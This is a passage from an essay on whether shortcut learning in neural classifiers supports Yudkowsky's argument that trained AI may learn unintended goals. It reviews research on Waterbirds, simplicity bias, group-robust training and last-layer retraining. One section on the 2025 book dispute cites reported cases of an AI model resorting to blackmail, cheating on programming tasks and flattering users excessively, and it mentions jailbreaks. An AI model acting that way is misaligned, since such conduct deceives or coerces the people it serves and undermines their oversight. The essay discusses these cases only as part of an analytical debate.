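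In an exchange with fellow AI researcher Shane Legg, Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect such a gap. A machine with bad goals would study people to predict and manipulate them. It would learn what makes them approve, including bribes and deception, but would have no reason to learn what they would approve of if they knew the facts. This describes language models poorly, because they learn by predicting text that includes people arguing about what would be right on reflection. But they may learn to predict those arguments without learning which conclusions are sound.

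The essay's chess example has also held up only in part. Yudkowsky cited the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves as an example of the fallacy of magical categories, and said that AI had turned out not to be that simple. The participant who quoted the passage about communication pointed out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learns in much this way from games against itself. The defender replied that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program for the board game Go, had relied heavily on searching through possible moves. Another participant then cited DeepMind's own finding that one of AlphaGo's networks, choosing moves without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Categories learned from examples turned out to be more useful than the essay suggested, though happiness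 has no exact rules like those that decide who wins a game.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizes motives. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that what developers think they are asking for has no simple, predictable relationship to what training produces. The motivations that develop may differ from the intended ones, and a more powerful AI may satisfy those motivations in ways nobody foresaw. Their main analogy is natural selection, which produced results that would have been hard to predict, such as the human taste for ice cream. This argument doesn't require a machine to misclassify anything, so a network without shortcuts would not refute it.

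Barnett and colleagues object that the book offers almost no evidence for this. By their count, the chapter presenting the main argument contains about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented AI company, but effectively no research on real systems. They ask for a theory of training that makes testable predictions about existing systems, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence. They consider the book's theory unfalsifiable because its supporters reinterpret it to fit each new result.

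The book's online supplement gives evidence from real systems, though not shortcuts in classifiers. Its cases include blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, antisemitic output from the chatbot Grok, and extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. They add that AI systems rarely behave this way.

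The essay's point about the word "alien" is fair, but it doesn't remove the danger. A commenter on the essay observed that a person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster simply by having preferences that others don't share.

The supplement gives much less weight to good behaviour, on the grounds that developers train language models repeatedly until they produce friendly answers. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is only partly apt, because nobody trained the coworker by correcting every failure to bring cookies, and a trained model would probably give friendly answers whether or not its motives were good. But friendly behaviour in situations unlike those in training should count for more, and the critics point out that millions of people use these systems in such situations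 every day.

The part of the dispute closest to the evidence from classifiers concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. The supplement treats a model's strange responses to such prompts as a guide to how it might behave if it became smarter and its environment changed. Barnett and colleagues reply that nothing suggests future systems will work in environments that select their inputs adversarially. Soares and Pope had disagreed about much the same point. Jailbreaks and misleading photographs don't show whether anything will search for a future system's errors.

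Some readers defended the book's reliance on theory. One argued that certain dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that critics dismiss any example researchers produce in a weaker one as artificial. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the book's confidence. If present systems can provide little evidence against the theory, their failures can't provide much evidence for it either.

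Shortcuts are more relevant to one of the critics' own claims. Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy with natural selection because selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. They compare gradient descent to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will predictably come to condemn it too, and conclude that "you do get what you train for." But gradient descent also directly adjusted every connection in the networks that learned to detect COVID-19 partly from text markers on X-rays. Those networks learned something that predicted their labels, as the critics would expect, but it was not what the people who trained them wanted.

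## Whether the data or the learner causes shortcuts

The people who trained the COVID-19 networks could reasonably blame their data, because the positive and negative scans came from different collections. If the data are always at fault, better data will fix the problem, as Hibbard's defenders expect. But a learner might favour a shortcut even when its training examples favour the intended feature. That would give more support to Yudkowsky's point about inductive bias, because the bias itself would lead the learner away from what people meant.

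### A classifier with two inputs

In this small example, both the data and the learner can contribute to a shortcut. A classifier receives two numbers for each picture, one for shape and one for background. The label is +1 or −1, and the shape number always equals it. The background number is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of the training pictures. Its larger size makes background the stronger signal, as it might be if it filled most of the picture. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers with the sign of the total.

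Let *m* be that total multiplied by the correct label. Researchers call *m* the margin, and it is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic loss, the usual measure of error for such a classifier, is log(1 + e^(−*m*)). To reduce it, gradient descent changes each weight by the average, over the training pictures, of

input × label × 1/(1 + e^*m*).

With both weights at zero, the last factor is 1/2 for every picture, so the first step changes the weights by

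- shape: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- background: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35.

A picture with a misleading background now has a margin of 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the classifier gets every such picture wrong. This would happen even if the background were right in only 60% of pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified network. If the shortcut is right in a share *α* of examples, the network learns it faster than the intended feature when the shortcut's strength times (2*α* − 1) exceeds the intended feature's strength. In the two-input example, this product is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, well above the intended feature's strength of 1.

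Further training corrects the mistake. The factor 1/(1 + e^*m*) is now about 0.01 for ordinary pictures and 0.97 for misleading ones, so the misleading 5% influence the next step more than the other 95%, and the background weight starts to fall. With a step size of 1, the classifier gets every picture right after about two dozen steps.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that if some linear rule fits every training example, the ratio between the weights in such training approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. That solution is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Ordinary pictures require shape weight + 3 × background weight ≥ 1, and misleading ones require shape weight − 3 × background weight ≥ 1. Adding these gives a shape weight of at least 1, so the solution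 has a shape weight of 1 and a background weight of 0, and the classifier ignores the background.

If the background is right in all the training pictures, only the requirement for ordinary pictures remains, and the smallest weights that meet it are (0.1, 0.3).

| Background right in training | Stage of training | Weights (shape, background) | Margin when the background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
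| 95% | First step | (0.5, 1.35) | −3.55 |
| 95% | Limit | (1, 0) | +1 |
| 100% | Limit | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |

The data and the learner both matter. Adding a few counterexamples changes the limit of training from a rule that fails on every picture with a misleading background to one that fails on none. But with the same 95% data, stopping training at different times can produce opposite answers on those pictures. With fully confounded data, the rule also depends on how the learner measures size. Dividing the background input by three would leave its information unchanged, but the limit would then give both inputs equal weight.

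Training also approaches the limit slowly, at a rate that Soudry and colleagues showed is only logarithmic. In the 95% case, the background weight settles near 0.49 rather than zero, while the shape weight grows by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training. A background ten times as strong as any in the training pictures would override the shape until training had run for over five million steps. A classifier can therefore be right on every picture of the usual kind and still keep enough of the shortcut to fail on an extreme one.

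### Memorizing the exceptions

Counterexamples stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut only if it has no other way to fit them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same example with 298 inputs of random noise added. Their shortcut took the values +10 and −10 and was right 90% of the time. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, but it scored below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. That is worse than guessing, even though one of its inputs still gave the right answer every time.

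The noise made this possible because it differs from example to example, so a suitable combination of noise inputs can pick out the hundred or so exceptions in the training set. Relying on the strong shortcut and memorizing the exceptions can take smaller weights than relying on the intended feature, but the memorization doesn't help with new exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when a classifier has fewer weights than training examples, if the shortcut is strong enough and the exceptions are few enough.

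They also proved that a classifier in this setting must rely on the intended feature alone if it has the same margin on every example and fewer inputs than examples. In their tests on images and text, loss functions that push margins towards equality reduced shortcut use. Since they changed the loss and not the data, the reduction is good evidence that the learner was partly responsible.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a more general condition, based on how large the weights must be to fit the data without the shortcut. A maximum-margin classifier must use the shortcut if fitting only the exceptions takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set, and it hardly uses the shortcut if the two are about equal. In the two-input example, both require a shape weight of 1, so a single exception would have been enough to keep the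 classifier from relying on the shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

A learner can also pick up a shortcut because the rule is simple. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple rules simplicity bias, and they often use it to explain why neural networks generalize. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argues that it also explains many failures. For example, a classifier that must tell white swans from bears can use colour, which works for almost every picture except those of polar bears, or shape, which works for nearly all the pictures but takes a more complicated rule.

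The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. Some features needed one cut, with all the positive examples on one side. Others had five alternating bands of positive and negative examples and needed four cuts. Either kind alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer indicated the label.

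Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output).

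They repeated the experiment with pictures that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and replacing the vehicles at random made no difference. One of these networks could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

These data were fully confounded and did not favour the vehicles, so the result could still be explained by the data. In another experiment, the data did favour the complex features. Several of them each predicted 100% of labels, while the simple feature was made noisy so that it could predict at most 95%. The networks still ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on new examples from the same distribution, when they could have scored 100%.

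This is the clearest case of a learner favouring a shortcut over a better feature, but the data were built for the purpose. Networks trained on ImageNet's thousand categories do learn complicated features. Complexity is hard to measure in such pictures, because nobody can count the straight pieces in the boundary between, say, cats and dogs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial pictures because researchers lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

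Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the bias is. Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the pursuit of large margins, but Shah and colleagues found that networks learned solutions with a small margin when combining features would have given a larger one. The explanations may apply to different learners, since Puli and colleagues' proof concerns linear classifiers.

Simplicity bias matters to the smiling-faces argument because it gives a reason to expect some unintended concepts over others, which the number of possible concepts does not. A rule that detects a curved mouth below two eyes is probably simpler than one that detects a happy person, and it would accept a molecular smiley face. That makes Yudkowsky's rival classification a more plausible outcome than most of the others that fit his examples.

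### Predictive features and available ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. For example, a large background may be more available than a small bird even if the bird predicts the label better.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can improve predictions on data like the training data. To account for this effect, Hermann and colleagues calculated how much an optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut and subtracted that from the trained model's reliance. The remainder is the reliance that comes from the learner rather than the data.

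One study used artificial data in which the intended feature predicted 90% of labels. It varied how well a shortcut predicted the label and how strongly the shortcut appeared in the input. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the intended feature, the networks relied more on the shortcut even if it predicted only 85% of labels. This bias toward the stronger feature was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

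That last result seems to conflict with the two-input example, in which a linear classifier depended heavily on how large the background numbers were. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' features were noisy, so no linear rule fitted every example and there was a single best setting of the weights. In that case, rescaling an input changes its weight but not the resulting rule. Scale affects a fully trained linear classifier when several rules fit perfectly, because the examples alone then don't determine which rule it learns.

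Their theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. The hidden units are linear in one version. In the other they are ReLUs, which pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. Write *a* for a feature's availability and *μ* for a quantity that rises with its predictivity. The linear network has no bias towards available features. For the ReLU network, the sign of

(*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

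gives the direction of the bias, with a positive sign meaning a bias towards the more available feature. A feature with lower predictivity can therefore win if its availability is high enough. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two features' effects first differ in a ninth derivative, so it is better evidence about the direction of the bias than about its size.

The researchers found the same pattern in images. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the colour of a larger object than on the colour of a smaller one, even when the smaller object was more predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. When they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's, accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier.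 Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

The optimal classifier is a demanding standard for photographs because it is given the kind of bird, while the network has to infer it from pixels. So some of the network's extra reliance on backgrounds may be a sensible response to birds that are hard to identify. Availability may also depend partly on the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), using its own measure of availability, finds that it rises as the shortcut correlates more strongly with the intended label.

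### Larger networks and small groups

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger networks depend more on crude cues in some conditions, contrary to the optimistic view that they should depend less. An overparameterized network has more than enough capacity to fit every training example. The researchers used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond. For CelebA, the task was to classify hair as blond or not. They measured worst-group error, the error rate for whichever combination of label and cue the network handles worst, such as blond men.

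They trained with reweighting, which makes each example from a small group count for more, so that every group has the same total influence.

| | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average error. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the result doesn't mean that small models avoid shortcuts by themselves.

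Sagawa and colleagues think the larger models favour whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorize. In one of their simulations, the shortcut was right in 90% of the 3,000 examples, so a model using it would have to memorize about 300. A model using only the intended feature would have to memorize more, nearly 500, because that feature was so noisy that the model would get about 16% wrong. When the shortcut is right only half the time, using it means memorizing 1,500 examples, and in that case larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

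Once a model fits all its training data, reweighting the examples can't change this choice, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples are present, not on their weights. Removing examples can change it. When the researchers made the groups in CelebA equal by discarding all but 3.4% of the data, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%. The same kind of network did badly or well depending on the balance of its data, which supports the optimists' emphasis on data more than their hopes for larger models.

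The theorem in the same paper requires an extreme imbalance of at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that increasing model size generally does not reduce worst-group performance under ordinary training without reweighting.

### A shortcut that suppresses the intended rule

Memorization can't be the whole explanation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that a network can learn a shortcut first even when it never trains on the same batch of examples twice.

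Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the intended rule, known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label without the other, so no linear rule can replace XOR. The third number is the shortcut. It is simpler to use than XOR and matches the label in all but a small fraction *λ* of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

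The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts with small random weights. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a new batch of examples. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR if there is no shortcut, and roughly how long this takes.

The theorem applies when the exceptions become rare fast enough as *d* grows, with *λ* shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. After about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR alone, it almost certainly gets nearly every input right when the third number matches the label, and nearly every input wrong when it doesn't. As *d* increases, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary inputs and 0% on exceptions. The proof divides training into phases:

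- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each hidden unit has an input weight on the third number and an output weight. By the end of this phase, the two have the same sign in every unit, so that all the units push the answer towards the third number.
- **Phase Ib** is longer but still brief. The weights on the third number grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, so they remain tiny. By the end, the network's answer is almost always the third number.
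- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The shortcut weights keep growing, but more and more slowly. Ordinary inputs have large positive margins and exceptions have negative margins of about the same size. The XOR weights hardly grow.

In phase II the shortcut suppresses the intended rule in two ways. Ordinary examples have such large margins that they contribute almost nothing to further steps, as in the two-input example, and the exceptions are too rare to compensate. The hidden units also become less sensitive to the first two numbers. A unit can learn XOR only from inputs for which those numbers affect whether it switches on, and as the weight on the third number grows, that number alone almost always determines whether the unit switches on. Both effects grow exponentially with the shortcut weight.

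The theorem covers training only up to roughly the point at which the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later. The proof of phase II also depends on the exceptions becoming ever rarer. If they remain a fixed share of the data, they eventually stop the shortcut weights from growing and can reverse them. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, some hidden units then learned XOR, while others kept the shortcut. At the largest values of *λ*, the networks eventually classified both ordinary inputs and exceptions correctly.

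LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealized single unit with a fixed share of exceptions. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In this simplified case, when counterexamples are rare, the learner takes longer to learn the intended rule but still learns it. That fits the optimistic view, as long as training continues long enough.

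The paper explains more about how shortcuts arise than about how common they are. It considers one intended feature and one shortcut, inputs that are all +1 or −1, and a network with two layers of weights. It acknowledges these limits and notes that real data may contain many competing features.

### From small networks to large pretrained ones

Most of these results describe networks that start from small random weights, whereas a large pretrained model already represents many features before it is trained for a particular task. In the two-input example, suppose that earlier training had made shape a much stronger signal, with values of +10 and −10. The model would then get every misleading picture right, both after the first step and in the limit, even if the background were right in all the training pictures. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly conjectures that a language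 model may correct errors in human feedback if pretraining makes the intended rule the simpler fit. As support, it cites experiments in which strong models trained on the answers of weaker ones corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes.

Pretraining could equally strengthen a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds also influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet, which had presumably learned to recognize scenes as well as objects. The theory therefore carries over better as a guide to measuring how strong and how frequent each feature is for a given model than as a prediction that the model will rely on the shortcut.

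Large language models show signs of learning simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI systems develop during training, cites evidence that these models learn early to predict a word from the one before it. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how a model can lower its loss by predicting the next word from a familiar phrase, before it has learned anything about the reasoning in the text. But a simple pattern learned early is not a shortcut if the model later stops depending on it.

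*Position* also questions the evidence for simplicity bias. Networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and simple patterns may be common in nature or in the data people collect. The apparent bias would then come partly from the data. This is a reasonable concern about the order in which networks learn patterns from ordinary text and photographs. It is less of a problem for experiments that keep the data fixed and change the learner. For example, Puli and colleagues changed the loss function, and Hermann and colleagues compared deep and shallow networks.

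## Whether a network that uses a shortcut has also learned the intended feature

Suppose a network is given a picture of a duck in a forest and labels it "landbird". It may never have learned what distinguishes ducks from forest birds and relied only on the trees, or it may have learned the difference but given the trees more weight. The answer is wrong in either case, so we can't tell from a test score which one happened.

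People who think shortcuts confirm Yudkowsky's argument would tend to expect the first explanation. If the examples never conveyed the intended concept, the network has nothing else to rely on when the cue fails. People who blame narrow data would more often expect the second, in which case a modest number of corrective examples should get the network to use the intended feature. The second explanation wouldn't refute the 2008 argument, because the network still acts on the wrong rule, but it would make the fault much easier to correct. It also resembles Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring, although a classifier doesn't care about anything, and the gap is between what it represents and what it uses.

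### Birds on the wrong background

Much of the research on this question uses Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures on which large networks did badly in the previous section. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it so that they could control how often the cue and the label disagree. They started with a collection of bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

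| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly but get every picture in two of the groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the rare combinations have enough pictures for a reliable estimate. The researchers calculate the average by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

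A ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way, learned to classify every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy in its worst group was only 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a network could get all of them wrong and lower its average by only 1.2 points.

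### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group-robust training, changes what the network minimizes. Write *L*(*g*) for the network's average error on group *g*. Ordinary training minimizes the sum over all groups of

(share of examples in *g*) × *L*(*g*),

while group-robust training minimizes

max *L*(*g*), taken over all groups *g*.

Waterbirds on land have little influence on the average error, but they determine the worst-group error whenever their error is the largest of any group. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high error, and uses these weights to scale the changes it makes to the network.

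Group-robust training is not enough by itself, because a large network can memorize the exceptions and reduce its training error to almost nothing in every group, which leaves no group to improve. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs with few blond men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either kind of training. The researchers then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly by penalizing large weights or stopping early. With a strong penalty, group-robust training reached 84.6% in the worst Waterbirds group, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every example can most easily lower its average error by getting the small groups wrong.

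The table shows the results for each method with the best settings the researchers found. The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the cue is words such as "never", which tend to appear when the sentences contradict each other.

| | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group-robust: average | Group-robust: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
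| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The gains are large, and average accuracy falls by a few points at most. But someone must suspect the background in advance and record which group each training picture belongs to. The record can be rough. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

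We can't tell from these gains why the ordinary network failed. Group-robust training adjusts the whole network, so it could have led the network to learn features of birds or to use features it had already learned.

### Taking the background away

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to distinguish between the two explanations. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, then tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey.

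| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never trained on birds against the wrong background, and it did worse than guessing in its worst group. When the birds were shown against a grey background, it was almost as accurate as a network trained only on such images. It could therefore recognize the birds, but in its worst group the backgrounds had more influence on its answers.

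The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-input classifier of the previous section. The researchers then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. When birds and backgrounds always matched in training, the network scored 36.1% in its worst group, and 92.7% once the researchers had removed the birds. So the network's reliance on backgrounds in the original task doesn't reflect a fixed preference for backgrounds over objects.

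### Retraining the last layer

A ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each label. If the features already describe the bird, new weights in the last layer should be enough to correct the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They trained the whole network on the confounded pictures in the ordinary way.
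2. They discarded the last layer and kept everything before it fixed.
3. They trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which all four groups were the same size.

Training a new last layer on about 500 balanced pictures not used to train the original network raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with group-robust training. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a harsher test, the researchers removed all 240 exceptions from the original network's training pictures. The resulting network scored 31.9% in its worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 89.9%. The new layer still had to train on exceptions, but only 56 waterbirds on land were available.

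The balanced pictures were probably too few to teach a network to recognize birds. Training every layer from scratch on them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%. The features must therefore already have contained the information needed to tell the birds apart, and the old last layer was giving it too little weight.

### Where the features came from

The network may have acquired that ability before it saw the Waterbirds pictures, since it had trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues started some runs from random weights instead of an ImageNet network. In others, they left the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a new last layer.

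| | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ImageNet start | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, random start | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Waterbirds, ImageNet features only | – | 88.7% |
| CelebA, ImageNet start | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, random start | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| CelebA, ImageNet features only | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, the useful bird features came mostly from ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet features alone reached 88.7%, while a network trained without them learned little about birds that a new last layer could use. The size of the dataset may explain that failure more than the backgrounds do, since 4,795 pictures are very few for training a network from scratch. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training pictures, a randomly initialised network learned more about hair colour than the ImageNet features contained. Its training examples were confounded,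 though 1,387 of them were pictures of blond men, which broke the pattern.

To test networks that had no earlier training and saw no examples that broke the pattern, the researchers used pictures like Shah and colleagues', with a handwritten zero or one in the top half. The bottom half, which defined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% in their worst group, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. A new last layer recovered much of the information about the bottom half when that half showed a digit or clothing, but much less when it showed a vehicle.

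That recovery could come from general features rather than from having learned the intended one, because a network that has learned to recognize a zero has learned to detect curves and edges, which are useful for other pictures too. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone and then gave them a new last layer for the full pictures. These networks still reached 92.5% with digits, 92.1% with clothing and 61.4% with vehicles. The networks trained on full, fully confounded pictures clearly beat the control only with digits, where they reached 99%. When 1% of the training pictures were exceptions, the networks trained on full pictures beat the control in all three cases.

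So a few exceptions in training seem to be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if it still relies on the shortcut. Without any exceptions, it may learn little about the intended feature unless earlier training has already taught it. This supports the optimists on partly confounded data, but less so on the fully confounded data of the 2008 argument, where their case depends on how much of the intended concept earlier training covered.

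Retraining the last layer also has limits on ordinary photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures from the texture dispute, the share of its answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that retraining the last layer only reweights existing features. If a single feature responds to both the object and the cue, no set of weights will separate them.

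Retraining the last layer needs far fewer group labels than group-robust training, but both methods need pictures in which the bird and the background don't match, and a person who knows that this is the mismatch that matters. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly every method in the field needs the same things. Even methods that ignore the groups during training use group-labeled examples to choose their settings.

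### Training classifiers to disagree

No labelled example separates the two classifications in Yudkowsky's two-dataset example, so neither method could start. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method for data of this kind. One network is trained to produce several rules that all fit the labels, and a person then chooses among them.

The network has a shared body and two or more last layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head must fit the labelled examples. The network also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which mix the features in new ways, such as a waterbird on land. On these, training penalizes the heads if one head's answers can be predicted from the other's. The measure is mutual information, the sum over all pairs of answers (*a*, *b*) of

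*p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often the first head answers *a* while the second answers *b*.

Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain the four Waterbirds groups in equal numbers. If both heads follow the background, they always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head reverses the other's answers, they never agree, but the mutual information is still 1 bit because each answer can be worked out from the other. This is why the researchers penalize mutual information instead of just rewarding disagreement. If one head follows the bird and the other the background, all four pairs of answers are equally common and the mutual information is zero. A further term keeps each head's answers in roughly the expected proportions, so that a head can't bring the mutual information to zero by giving every unlabelled picture the same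 label.

In the second stage, the method finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. The head that classifies the most of these correctly becomes the classifier.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with all the exceptions removed from the labelled set. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two networks trained independently, without the penalty, reached 34.8% when the researchers combined their answers and 36.0% when they used labels to choose the better one. Both networks had evidently learned the same shortcut, so neither was a good classifier. On pictures of a digit above a car or truck, the new method exceeded 75%, while standard methods did no better than guessing.

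The new method also needed few labels. With four, it outperformed last-layer retraining with 128, though the comparison somewhat favours the new method because it also learned from the unlabelled mixed pictures. In the digit-and-vehicle test, one label was enough to identify the better head. A person who knew the classifier's purpose could also choose without a new label by looking at the two heads' heatmaps for one training picture, since one was brightest on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

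This is the most direct answer to the claim that confounded examples can't convey a concept. The examples still don't convey it, but the learner can discover that they are ambiguous and ask a question to settle which concept is meant. The missing information comes from whoever collects the unlabelled pictures and whoever chooses the head.

In the Waterbirds test, half of the unlabelled pictures had mismatched backgrounds. If none had, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would have given identical answers, and nothing would have pushed the heads towards those two rules. Too few mismatched pictures can also be a problem. If the labels are equally common and only 5% of the pictures are mismatched, a head that follows the bird and one that follows the background have a mutual information of about 0.71 bits, so the penalty would favour some other pair of rules that is closer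 to independent.

The method did less well when the shortcut was imperfect. On the standard version of CelebA, its accuracy in the worst group was 55.0%, while a rival method reached 81.1% with settings chosen for worst-group accuracy. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, the rival fell to 40.6% and Lee and colleagues' method stayed at 55.0%. Their method depends less on knowing the groups, which is an advantage if nobody has identified the shortcut.

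### Smiling faces with words written on them

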